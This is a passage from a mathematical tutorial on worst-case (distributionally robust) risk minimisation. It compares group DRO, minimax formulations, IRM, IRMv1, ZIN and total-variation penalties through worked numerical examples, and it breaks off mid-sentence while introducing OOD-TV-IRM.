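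In the scaling example, where the environments multiply the input by $s=0.5$, 1 or 2, the environments $s=0.5$ and $s=2$ tie for the highest risk at the solution $\phi=0.8$. Their risks have slopes −0.6 and 2.4 there, so the worst-case risk has a kink and no gradient. It does have subgradients, the slopes of lines that touch the graph at the kink and never rise above it. These are the numbers from −0.6 to 2.4. Because the worst-case risk is convex and zero is one of its subgradients at $\phi=0.8$, that point is a minimum. Both formulations have the same subgradients because they have the same graph.

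If the two formulations were equal only at the solution, minimizing one might not minimize the other. For example, the objective $(2\phi-1)^2$, which uses only the classifier 2, equals the worst-case risk of 0.36 at the solution, $\phi=0.8$. But its minimum is at $\phi=0.5$, where the risk in environment $s=0.5$ is 0.56. A learner that started at the solution and minimized this objective would move away from it.

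### How close do the objectives have to be?

We often can't expect an exact map from environments to classifiers. Let $F(\Phi)$ be the worst-case risk over environments and $G(\Phi)$ the worst-case risk over classifiers. If they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every $\Phi$, then the value of $F$ at a minimiser of $G$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of the minimum of $F$. If the optimiser stops at a point where $G$ is $\delta$ above its minimum, the bound becomes $2\varepsilon+\delta$.

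The factor of 2 is necessary in general. Suppose $F$ is 0 at one feature extractor and $2\varepsilon$ at another, while $G$ is $\varepsilon$ at both. Minimising $G$ may then select the second, where $F$ is $2\varepsilon$ above its minimum. But if $G$ never exceeds $F$, the minimum of $G$ is at most the minimum of $F$, so the bound only has to include the gap between $F$ and $G$ at the chosen $\Phi$, and it improves to $\varepsilon$.

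Two objectives with similar values can still have different slopes. Adding $0.01\sin(1000\phi)$ to the worst-case risk in the scaling example changes it by at most 0.01, but changes its slope by up to 10. An exact minimiser of the altered objective would still have a worst-case risk within 0.02 of the optimum. But gradient descent with small steps could stop in a small dip near $\phi=1$, where the worst-case risk is about 1. The $2\varepsilon$ bound applies only if the optimiser gets close to the global minimum of $G$.

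### Reweighting a finite list

With finitely many environments, the learner could compute the risk in each one and update the model on the worst. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method of this kind was sometimes unstable, so they weighted all the environments instead of choosing one. Their algorithm for group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps a non-negative weight $q_k$ for each environment, with the weights summing to 1. At each step it draws an example from some environment $k$, multiplies $q_k$ by the exponential of a constant times the loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model using the example's gradient multiplied by $q_k$. Environments with high losses gain weight and so influence later steps more.

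The scaling example illustrates this, using exact risks instead of sampled losses. Start with equal weights and $\phi=1$, where the risks are 0.25, 0 and 1. With a constant of 1, the weights become 0.257, 0.200 and 0.543. The weighted gradient is 2.05, so subtracting 0.1 times the gradient moves $\phi$ to 0.795, almost exactly the solution. But the weight on $s=2$ is still the largest, so the next step lowers $\phi$ to 0.683. The risk at $s=0.5$ is then the largest, and its weight starts to catch up with the weight on $s=2$.

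Because of this overshooting, it helps to average the models from all the steps. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses under standard boundedness conditions, the averaged model's expected excess worst-case risk shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their weights. They report a running time within 5% of ordinary training's.

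The same algorithm works with one weight for each classifier in $\Omega$, and every number in the example stays the same. But group DRO needs labelled examples from every environment, each marked with its environment. The classifier version needs labelled reference data and a correct list of classifiers, but no data from the other environments. For example, an engineer who knows that three sensors differ only in gain could train on records from one of them.

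The two formulations also have different sources of error. When an environment has few examples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, the estimate of its risk is poor. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to the loss of a group with $n_k$ examples, where $C$ is a constant they tune. With strong regularisation, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. If every classifier in $\Omega$ uses the same reference examples, the correction is the same for all of them and cannot change which is worst. But collecting more reference data does not fix a wrong classifier in $\Omega$.

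The method in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs a third combination of data: labelled examples from several sources and unlabelled inputs from the target population. As in Guo's earlier work on regression, the target's inputs stay fixed and the adversary mixes the sources' relations between inputs and labels. This is the same problem as group DRO if all the sources have the target's input distribution; otherwise the solutions usually differ. In a simulation with two sources, the new method had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO, but this was almost guaranteed because the comparison used the worst-case risk that the new method minimises.

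The fact that two objectives share minimisers means little when there are very many of them. A large network can fit every training example, which makes the loss nearly zero in all groups and so minimises both the average and the worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. With the usual regularisation, ordinary training and group DRO both had 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, neither could fit the training data perfectly, and test accuracy on the worst group was 37.8% for ordinary training and 86.7% for group DRO.

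This limits what we can infer about trained networks from the equality of the two formulations. Gradient descent with exact gradients would follow the same path in both if it started from the same point. With randomly sampled examples, the paths can diverge and end at different minimisers, which may perform differently on new data.

### Searching a continuous set

If $\Omega$ contains every multiplier between 0.5 and 2, the learner cannot give each one a weight and usually has to search for the worst. With $\Phi$ fixed, an inner loop moves $w$ a small step in the direction that raises the risk on the reference data. If $w$ leaves $\Omega$, the loop moves it back to the nearest point in $\Omega$. After some number of repetitions, the learner takes a gradient step on $\Phi$ with $w$ fixed, and the search starts again. This requires labelled reference data, a description of $\Omega$ precise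 enough to determine when $w$ has left it, and a risk that is differentiable in $w$.

The search returns a classifier in $\Omega$, so an incomplete search can understate the worst-case risk but cannot overstate it. If the search always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, the one-sided bound applies, and minimising the reported risk gives a solution whose worst-case risk is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Taking more gradient ascent steps may not reduce this error, because the search can end at a local maximum below the global one.

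Suppose the search always starts at $w=0.9$. The risk $(w\phi-1)^2$ is lowest at $w=1/\phi$, and ascent moves away from that point. For positive $\phi$ below 1.11, $1/\phi$ is above 0.9, so the search decreases $w$ to 0.5. At $\phi=1$ it finds a risk of 0.25, although the risk at $w=2$ is 1. The learner then increases $\phi$ when it should decrease it, because the slope in $\phi$ is −0.5 at $w=0.5$ but 4 at $w=2$. Once $\phi$ passes 1.11, the search goes to $w=2$ and the learner decreases $\phi$ again. With small steps, $\phi$ stays near 1.11, where the true worst-case risk is 1.49, compared with 1 from fitting the reference data without any robustness.

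A second search starting at 1.9 solves the problem here, because for every positive $\phi$ at least one of the two searches ends at the worst multiplier. Knowing how many starting points are enough is much harder in higher dimensions.

Some methods combine a search over replacement examples with a finite list of groups. For each training example, the algorithm in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) first searches for a replacement that maximises a penalised loss. It then averages the resulting losses within each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses and updates the model.

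Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, perturb the learner's own weights, as SAM does, and then compare the groups at the perturbed model. They find the perturbation with a single gradient step on the pooled loss, so it need not be the worst one for any particular group. In the regression example with coefficients 1 and 3, suppose 90% of the data have coefficient 1. At $\beta=1.9$, the gradient of the pooled loss is positive, so the step increases $\beta$. Increasing $\beta$ by 0.5 gives a largest group risk of 1.96, but decreasing it by 0.5 gives 2.56. This calculation leaves out their rescaling of the perturbation, which would change its length but not its direction.

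### Replacing $\Omega$ by its convex hull

In the scaling example the worst multiplier is always at an end of the interval. More generally, suppose the risk is convex in $w$, and let $w=\sum_k\lambda_kw_k$ be a weighted average of classifiers in $\Omega$. Then for every $\Phi$

$$R(w\circ\Phi)\le\sum_k\lambda_kR(w_k\circ\Phi)\le\max_kR(w_k\circ\Phi).$$

No classifier in the convex hull of $\Omega$ is worse than the worst one in $\Omega$. Since the hull contains $\Omega$, the maximum over the hull equals the maximum over $\Omega$. This holds for every $\Phi$, so replacing $\Omega$ with its hull doesn't change the training objective.

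A designer can fill in a finite set so that a gradient search can move through it, or reduce a continuous set to its corners and check each one. Checking every corner avoids bad local maxima, but the number of corners grows quickly with the number of parameters. If 20 parameters each have their own range, there are $2^{20}$ corners, over a million.

The risk is convex in $w$ for a linear classifier with squared error or cross-entropy. It may not be convex for a classifier with several layers, or for the error rate. For example, suppose two data points, both with positive labels, have features $(-3,1)$ and $(1,-3)$. The classifier with weights $(1,0)$ gives scores of −3 and 1, so it misclassifies only the first. The classifier with weights $(0,1)$ misclassifies only the second. Averaging their weights gives a classifier that scores both points −1 and misclassifies both. Expanding the set from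 these two classifiers to their convex hull would therefore raise the worst error rate from 50% to 100%.

### Can the adversary move first?

Both algorithms alternate between updating the learner and updating the adversary, although in the original problem the learner commits first. If the adversary committed first, the learner could adapt to its choice, so the value would either fall or stay the same. When it stays the same, one fixed mixture of environments is as hard for the learner as an adversary who responds to the learner's choice.

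The usual tool for proving this is Sion's minimax theorem. Let $f(x,y)$ be a function that one player minimises over $x$ and the other maximises over $y$. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) gives the conditions as follows:

- The sets of available $x$ and $y$ are convex, and at least one of them is compact. In finite dimensions, compact means closed and bounded.
- For each $y$, $f$ is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in $x$.
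- For each $x$, $f$ is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in $y$.

Semicontinuity rules out certain jumps, and every continuous function is semicontinuous. A function is quasi-convex if, for every level $c$, the points where it is at most $c$ form a convex set, and quasi-concave if the same holds for the points where it is at least $c$. Under these conditions, the order of the moves doesn't change the value, provided we write infima and suprema where a minimum or maximum may not exist.

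If both sets are compact, each player also has an optimal choice, as *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) notes. Together the two choices form a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) proves this directly for continuous functions that are convex in one variable and concave in the other, on compact convex sets with nonempty interiors. Mixture weights must sum to 1, so the set they form has no interior. To apply this theorem, we can drop the last weight, which the others determine.

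Mixture weights satisfy the adversary's side of the conditions for any loss, because they form a compact convex set and the risk $\sum_kq_kR(\Phi,e_k)$ is linear, and therefore concave, in them. On the learner's side, it is enough that each environment's risk is convex in $\Phi$. Quasi-convexity of each risk is not enough, because a weighted average of quasi-convex functions may not be quasi-convex.

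In the scaling example, put a weight of 0.8 on $s=0.5$ and 0.2 on $s=2$. The risk is

$$0.8(0.5\phi-1)^2+0.2(2\phi-1)^2=(\phi-0.8)^2+0.36.$$

The learner's best reply is $\phi=0.8$, with a risk of 0.36. There, the environments $s=0.5$ and $s=2$ both have a risk of 0.36 and $s=1$ has 0.04, so the adversary cannot raise the risk by changing the mixture. This is a saddle point, and its mixture is called least favourable because no other mixture gives the learner a higher minimum risk. The slopes at the kink, −0.6 and 2.4, also cancel when weighted by 0.8 and 0.2.

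If the adversary must announce a single $s$ first, the learner chooses $\phi=1/s$ and has a risk of 0. The order of moves therefore changes the risk by 0.36.

### Mixing distributions and averaging classifiers

Averaging the parameters doesn't close this gap in classifier space. With the same weights, the average of the classifiers 0.5 and 2 is 0.8, and its risk at $\phi=0.8$ is $(0.64-1)^2$, or about 0.13. The learner could also reduce the risk to 0 by replying with $\phi=1.25$. Allowing every multiplier from 0.5 to 2 gives the adversary a convex set, but this doesn't help because the risk is convex in $w$, while Sion's theorem needs it to be quasi-concave. At $\phi=0.8$, only the multipliers 0.5 and 2 have a risk of at least 0.36, and these two points don't form a convex set.

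The adversary can instead choose a classifier at random, 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. The expected risk is linear in these probabilities, so the saddle point is the same as for environments. This also holds for infinitely many classifiers if $\Omega$ is compact and the risk is continuous in $w$, because the probability distributions on a compact set also form a compact set in a suitable sense.

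There are parameters that we can average as if we were mixing distributions. For a linear model with cross-entropy loss, Guo and colleagues write the risk under source weights $\gamma_l$ as

$$\sum_l\gamma_l\,\theta^\top\mu^{(l)}+S(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ contains the model's parameters. The term $S$ depends on the target's inputs but not on the labels, so each source enters only through the vector $\mu^{(l)}$. The risk is linear in this vector, so averaging the vectors has exactly the same effect as mixing the sources' label distributions. They solve the problem with an algorithm called Mirror Prox. It takes a trial step for both players and then updates from the original point, using the gradients at the trial point. This anticipates the other player's response and helps with the overshooting we saw in group DRO.

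### Can one fixed mixture replace the maximum?

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, remark that under mild conditions a worst-case problem has the same minimum value as ordinary risk minimisation under some single distribution. Equal minimum values do not guarantee the same solutions, so training on a least favourable mixture, if one exists, may not solve the worst-case problem. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is continuous and convex in the model's parameters, and the sets of models and distributions are convex and compact, then each minimiser of the worst-case risk also minimises the expected loss under some distribution in the family.

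They also show that this can fail when the loss is not convex. Suppose there are three models and two environments. The first model has risks of 0 and 1 in the two environments, the second has risks of 1 and 0, and the third has a risk of 0.6 in both. The third model has the lowest worst-case risk. But under any weighting of the two environments, one of the first two models has an average risk of at most 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third.

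Even in the convex case, finding the right weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Equal weights in the scaling example give $\phi=2/3$ instead of 0.8. Sagawa and colleagues tested weights inversely proportional to group size on the language task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. On the two image tasks, this weighting came much closer to group DRO, with 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA.

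When the least favourable distribution has several best replies, some of them may not be robust. Suppose the learner must guess a binary label without any inputs, and the adversary may choose any probability for the label 1. The least favourable probability is 1/2, under which every guess has an error rate of 50%. "Always guess 1" is therefore a best reply, but its worst-case error rate is 100%. Guessing by tossing a fair coin has an error rate of 50% whatever probability the adversary chooses. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, allow random predictions like this because they make the learner's set of rules convex. Their theorem guarantees that some best reply is robust, but they need a continuity condition to conclude that every best reply is robust, and the error rate does not satisfy it.

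They also give a worst-case problem whose solution is ordinary least squares. The adversary may choose any distribution that keeps the observed inputs, the mean of $y^2$ and the mean product of $y$ with each input. These quantities determine the squared error of every linear predictor, so the adversary cannot change the risk of the least-squares solution. If it chooses a distribution where the conditional mean of $y$ given the inputs equals the least-squares solution, no predictor, linear or nonlinear, has lower risk.

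At a saddle point, the learner's predicted probabilities need not equal those of the least favourable distribution. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) derives the relation between them for a family of losses. One member is $2(1-\sqrt h)$, where $h$ is the probability the learner gives to the correct label. If the least favourable distribution gives two labels probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the learner minimizes its expected loss by predicting 0.9 and 0.1, whereas under cross-entropy it would predict 0.75 and 0.25.

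Fixed weights are still useful for checking a solution, whether or not a saddle point exists. For any weights, the lowest achievable weighted risk is a lower bound on the best worst-case risk, and the worst-case risk of any trained model is an upper bound. In the scaling example, $\phi=0.795$ has a worst-case risk of 0.363. The weights after the first step of group DRO give a lower bound of only 0.179, but the weights 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.36, so the model is within 0.003 of optimal. This check is rarely possible for a neural network, because the lower bound requires the global minimum of the weighted risk, which training is not guaranteed to find.

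## How does invariant risk minimization use the equivalence?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is the best choice in every training environment. Lai and Wang, who set out to explain IRM, remark that it and a later method called ZIN implicitly use the equivalence in Theorem 3.7. To test this remark, we need to know what these methods minimise and which classifiers they vary.

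*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) motivates IRM with the cow photographs. Suppose 80% of the cows stand in green pastures in one country and 90% in another. Green predicts "cow" well in both countries, but not equally well. Pooling the photographs discards this difference. If they are kept separate by country, a learning algorithm can detect that the best use of the background varies while the best use of the animal's shape does not.

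Formally, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R(w\circ\Phi,e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R(\bar w\circ\Phi,e)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}.$$

Invariant risk minimization learns both the features $\Phi$ and the classifier $w$. It minimizes the total risk across environments, but only among pairs where no other classifier on the same features has lower risk than $w$ in any environment.

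The paper's first example has an input $X_1$ with variance $\sigma^2$ and a label $Y$ equal to $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A second input $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. With both inputs, the best linear weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. With $X_1$ alone, the best weight is 1 in both. IRM therefore keeps $X_1$ and discards $X_2$, although this raises the squared error from below 1 to 10 and 20. If a later environment replaces $X_2$ with a constant of a million, IRM's classifier will have a much lower error than one that uses both inputs.

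IRM does poorly in the scaling example, where environments multiply the input by $s=0.5$, 1 or 2, even though condition 2a holds exactly. For any nonzero $\phi$, the best classifier in environment $s$ multiplies the feature by $1/(s\phi)$. This differs between environments, so no classifier meets IRM's constraint of being optimal in all of them. At $\phi=0$ every classifier is equally good, and the constraint holds trivially. IRM must therefore predict 0 everywhere, which has a risk of 1, while the minimax solution has a worst-case risk of 0.36.

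### From IRM to IRMv1

The constraint contains an optimisation problem for each environment, which makes IRM hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They first consider the squared distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, but this penalty can be discontinuous at the correct solution. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and the learner should find $c=0$. As $c$ approaches 0, the best classifier multiplies the second feature by an ever larger number to undo the shrinking, so the penalty grows without limit. At $c=0$ it drops to zero.

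The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ avoids this problem, because it is zero at a best classifier and varies smoothly with the features. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out that the risk is convex in $w$ for squared error and cross-entropy, so a zero gradient guarantees that $w$ is optimal.

The gradient depends on how one splits the predictor, however. Multiplying the features by 0.1 and the classifier by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the gradient by 10. A learner could make the penalty as small as it liked in this way, so Arjovsky and colleagues fix the classifier at 1 and let $\Phi$ be the whole predictor. The result is IRMv1:

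$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}\Big[R(\Phi,e)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R(w\cdot\Phi,e)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the scaling example with $\lambda=10$, the solution is $\phi\approx0.018$, whose worst-case risk is 0.98.

A small penalty isn't reliable evidence of invariance, even when the classifier is fixed. In the scaling example, the squared gradients at $\phi=0.01$ sum to only 0.002, yet the best classifiers for the three environments are 200, 100 and 50. *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and Soboczenski, 2021) cites counterexamples in which the penalty is arbitrarily small although the features are not invariant.

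### Inferring the environments

IRM needs to know which environment each example came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, drop this requirement. Their method uses auxiliary information about each example, such as the time or place of recording, to infer a partition into $K$ environments. A function $\rho$ gives each example a share in every environment, and the shares sum to 1. Let $R_k$ be the loss over the data when each example counts according to its share in environment $k$. ZIN solves

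$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\big[R_k(w\circ\Phi)-R_k(w_k\circ\Phi)\big].$$

Maximising over $w_k$ means fitting the best classifier to environment $k$. Each bracket is then the amount by which the loss in environment $k$ would fall if it had its own classifier on the same features, and the adversary chooses the partition that makes the total reduction largest. If the features are invariant, the total reduction should be small for every partition the auxiliary information allows.

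Lin and colleagues prove that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify invariant features. Suppose one feature equals a binary label 75% of the time in the pooled data, a second equals it 85% of the time, and their errors are independent given the label. The data may come from two equally large environments in which the first feature is always 75% accurate, while the second is 80% accurate in one environment and 90% in the other. The second feature could instead be 85% accurate in both environments, while the first is 80% accurate in one and 70% in the other. Both explanations give the same pooled distribution, but the invariant feature is the first in one explanation and the second in the other.

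They tested this on two sets of coloured digits, one where the invariant feature was the digit's shape and one where it was the colour. EIIL, an earlier method that infers environments from an ordinarily trained model, reached 67.2% test accuracy on the first set and 17.8% on the second. IRM with the true environments reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

In Lai and Wang's description of ZIN, the adversary mixes a few basic environments to maximise the squared gradient with respect to $w$, whereas in the original it maximises the reduction in loss from giving each environment its own classifier. These quantities can rank environments differently. In the scaling example at $\phi=0.8$, a separate classifier would reduce the loss by 0.36 in both $s=0.5$ and $s=2$, but the squared gradient is 16 times as large at $s=2$.

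### Do IRM and ZIN rely on Theorem 3.7?

If the classifier $w(e)$ that stands in for an environment in Theorem 3.7 were the classifier that IRM is meant to find, it would be the same for all environments, and $\Omega$ would have a single member. Condition 2a would then require $R(\Phi,e)=R(w\circ\Phi)$ for every $e$, so every feature extractor would have the same risk in every environment, and its worst-case risk would equal its average risk. IRM does not assume equal risks across environments, and the invariant predictor in its first example has risks of 10 and 20.

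Alternatively, $w(e)$ might be the best classifier for environment $e$. In the scaling example with $\phi=0.8$ and $s=2$, this classifier is 0.625. Its risk on the reference data is $(0.625\times0.8-1)^2=0.25$, but the model's risk in the environment is 0.36. The best classifier also changes with $\phi$, which violates Condition 2a.

IRM aims to minimize the worst-case risk over all environments that may occur, but Arjovsky and colleagues reject minimax training on the available environments for this purpose. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the minimax solution is a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training risks, so it can depend on a spurious input just as the solution from ordinary training can. In their example, the environment with $\sigma^2=20$ has the higher risk unless the predictor uses $X_2$ alone with a weight of 1, in which case the risks are equal. The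 minimax solution is therefore the best predictor for that environment, which gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.95.

Ahuja and colleagues argue directly from invariance to the worst case, without needing a map from environments to classifiers. They assume that there are features $Z$ for which the label's mean $m(Z)$ and variance $\xi^2$ given $Z$ are the same in every environment. They also assume that, in at least one possible environment, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label once $Z$ is known.

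Under squared error, the predictor $m(Z)$ has risk $\xi^2$ in every environment. No predictor has a lower risk in the special environment, because $Z$ contains everything useful there. So no predictor has a worst-case risk below $\xi^2$, and $m(Z)$ is a minimax solution. The same argument would work if the noise varied between environments, provided the special environment was the noisiest.

This argument uses equal risks at the invariant solution only, whereas Condition 2a with a constant classifier would require them at every $\Phi$.

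ZIN maximises a penalty, whereas a worst-case method maximises the risk. In the scaling example at $\phi=0.7$, the risk is largest at $s=0.5$, where it is 0.4225. The gradient with respect to the classifier is largest at $s=2$, where it is 1.12 and the risk is 0.16. An adversary who maximises the gradient therefore picks $s=2$, and a learner who responds to that environment decreases $\phi$, while the minimax learner would increase it.

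### Equal risks, unequal gradients

Lai and Wang's analysis of IRM as a total-variation method needs more than equal risks. It replaces an average over environments of gradients in the deployed classifier, the one that IRMv1 fixes at 1, with an average over reference classifiers $w(e)$. Wang and colleagues restate the identity as

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\leftarrow\rho}\big[|\nabla_wR(w\circ\Phi)|\big]=\sum_i\rho_i\,|\nabla_wR(w\circ\Phi,e_i)|,$$

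where $\rho_i$ is the probability of environment $e_i$ and the expectation on the left uses the distribution that $\rho$ induces on the classifiers.

Condition 2a doesn't imply this, because it equates the risks for one deployed classifier, while a gradient also depends on the risk at nearby classifiers. In the scaling example, $w$ is the deployed classifier and $v$ is the reference classifier. The risk in environment $s$ is $(ws\phi-1)^2$, so its slope at $w=1$ is $2s\phi(s\phi-1)$. The risk on the reference data is $(v\phi-1)^2$, so its slope at $v=s$ is $2\phi(s\phi-1)$. At $\phi=0.8$, these formulas give the following values.

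| Environment $s$ | Risk in both formulations | Gradient in the deployed classifier | Gradient in the reference classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.48 | −0.96 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.92 | 0.96 |

With equal weights, the right side of the identity is 0.907 and the left side is 0.747. The deployed gradient is $s$ times the reference gradient, because changing $w$ by a small amount changes $v=ws$ by $s$ times that amount.

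A dead sensor, with $s=0$, shows the difference more clearly. The model receives only zeros, so every deployed classifier has the same risk. The deployed gradient is therefore 0, and so is the IRMv1 penalty for this environment. The reference classifier is also 0, but its gradient at $\phi=0.8$ is −1.6.

If an environment multiplies the features by a matrix $A$, the reference classifier is $A^\top w$ and the deployed gradient is $A$ times the reference gradient. The two gradients have the same length when $A$ is a rotation or a reflection, so reversing a feature's sign does not change the gradient's length. Most other matrices change it.

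Even the choice of reference data affects the penalty. If we use the environment $s=2$ as the reference, the matching classifiers become 0.25, 0.5 and 1. All three risks stay the same, but every reference gradient doubles, so every squared gradient quadruples. A designer would have to divide $\lambda$ by 4 to keep the same training objective.

Like Condition 2a, the identity holds by definition if a "classifier" may carry its environment's name.

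### Total variation of the risk

The total variation of a function of one variable is the total amount by which it rises and falls. In the scaling example, let $\phi=0.8$ and let $w$ range from 0.5 to 2. The risk on the reference data falls from 0.36 at $w=0.5$ to 0 at $w=1.25$ and rises back to 0.36 at $w=2$, so its total variation is 0.72. Dividing by the interval's length of 1.5 gives an average absolute gradient of 0.48.

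The coarea formula computes the same quantity level by level. The risk takes each value between 0 and 0.36 twice, so its variation is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. In several dimensions, the formula adds up, over all values, the size of the surface where the risk equals that value.

Lai and Wang treat IRM's penalty as a total-variation penalty of the kind used to remove noise from images. TV-$\ell_2$ adds up the squared gradients of an image, and TV-$\ell_1$ adds up their absolute values. If brightness rises by 1 over a distance of 1, both penalties equal 1. If the same rise happens over a distance of 0.1, TV-$\ell_1$ is still 1, but TV-$\ell_2$ is 10. TV-$\ell_1$ can therefore smooth out noise while keeping the sharp edges of objects.

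IRMv1 squares its gradients, so Lai and Wang identify it with a TV-$\ell_2$ penalty. They propose a TV-$\ell_1$ alternative, IRM-TV-$\ell_1$:

$$\min_\Phi\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\Phi)]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_wR(w\circ\Phi)|]\big)^2\Big\}.$$

This penalty averages the absolute value of the gradient over $w$, then squares the result. With $w$ uniform between 0.5 and 2 and $\phi=0.8$, it equals $0.48^2\approx0.230$, while averaging the squared gradients gives 0.307. Minimax-TV-$\ell_1$, a companion method for unknown environments, weights the environments equally in the average risk but uses separate weights $\rho$ in the penalty, chosen to maximise it.

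Lai and Wang expect the edge-preserving property to help the learner keep invariant features. The analogy with images seems loose, though, because an image has edges worth keeping, whereas the penalty here is meant to flatten the risk as a function of the classifier.

The variation does have a useful connection with worst-case risk. Suppose $w$ is uniform on an interval of length $L$ and the risk is continuous in $w$. The risk equals its average somewhere on the interval, and going from there to its maximum uses up at least the difference between the two. Since the total variation is $L\,\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_wR|]$,

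$$\max_wR(w\circ\Phi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\Phi)]+L\,\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_wR(w\circ\Phi)|].$$

A learner that minimises the right side minimises an upper bound on the worst-case risk, but it may not choose the model with the lowest worst-case risk. In the scaling example with $L=1.5$, it chooses $\phi=0.625$, which has a worst-case risk of 0.473, compared with the optimum of 0.36.

### Can the penalty reproduce the maximum?

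The two TV-$\ell_1$ objectives square the average gradient, which matters when the gradient is small. Lai and Wang show with a counterexample that a fixed $\lambda$ may then fail to give the worst-case solution. In it, $w$ is uniform on $[-0.9,0.1]$. The risk is $w\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is a single number. A real loss is rarely linear and negative, but adding a constant would not change the calculation.

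The worst-case risk is $0.1\Phi$ for positive $\Phi$ and $0.9|\Phi|$ for negative $\Phi$, so the minimax solution is $\Phi=0$. The average of $w$ is −0.4 and the absolute gradient is $|\Phi|$, which makes the penalised objective

$$-0.4\,\Phi+\lambda\Phi^2.$$

For $\lambda>0$, its minimum is at $\Phi=0.2/\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the minimum is at $\Phi=0.2$, where the worst-case risk is 0.02. A larger $\lambda$ brings the solution closer to 0, but no finite $\lambda$ makes it exactly 0.

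The squaring causes the failure here. Without it, the objective with $\lambda=0.5$ is $-0.4\Phi+0.5|\Phi|$, which equals the worst-case risk for every $\Phi$. Removing the squaring doesn't always fix the problem, though. In the scaling example with $w$ uniform between 0.5 and 2, the average risk and the average absolute gradient are both increasing in $\phi$ at $\phi=0.8$, so decreasing $\phi$ slightly lowers the objective. No fixed $\lambda\ge0$ therefore makes 0.8 the solution, whether or not one squares the average gradient.

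Theorems 3.8 and 3.9 allow $\lambda$ to depend on $\Phi$. Between them they state that a suitable $\lambda_\Phi$ closes the gap between the penalised objective and the worst-case risk, for both IRM-TV-$\ell_1$ and Minimax-TV-$\ell_1$. For IRM-TV-$\ell_1$ we can find it by setting the two equal and solving:

$$\lambda_\Phi=\frac{\max_wR(w\circ\Phi)-\mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\Phi)]}{\big(\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_wR(w\circ\Phi)|]\big)^2}.$$

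In the counterexample, the numerator is $0.5|\Phi|$ and the denominator is $\Phi^2$, so $\lambda_\Phi=0.5/|\Phi|$. This grows without limit as $\Phi$ approaches the solution, $\Phi=0$. At the solution, the risk doesn't depend on $w$, so any $\lambda$ works. In the scaling example, $\lambda_\Phi$ is about 1.04 at $\phi=0.8$ and 4.41 at $\phi=0.1$.

The formula needs a non-zero denominator. On an interval, an average absolute gradient of zero means that the risk is constant, so the numerator is zero too. But if $\Omega$ contains two separate classifiers at local minima with different risks, both gradients are zero while the worst risk still exceeds the average, and no $\lambda$ can make up the difference. This cannot happen if the risk is convex in $w$, because every local minimum is then a global minimum.

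A more serious limitation is that the numerator contains $\max_wR(w\circ\Phi)$, which the penalised objective is meant to replace. Anyone who can compute $\lambda_\Phi$ from this formula can minimise the worst-case risk directly.

The theorems also give no reason to prefer total variation over other penalties, because any penalty that is positive wherever the maximum exceeds the average would work with its own $\lambda_\Phi$. If the penalty were always 1, for instance, $\lambda_\Phi$ would be the maximum minus the average. The theorems show that a suitable multiplier exists, but the penalty is useful only if someone can approximate that multiplier without solving the original problem.

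### Learning the penalty strength

Wang and colleagues try to supply the missing $\lambda_\Phi$ with a neural network. Their method, OOD-TV-IRM, computes $\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)$ from the parameters of the feature extractor, where $\Psi$ contains the parameters of the new network, and solves

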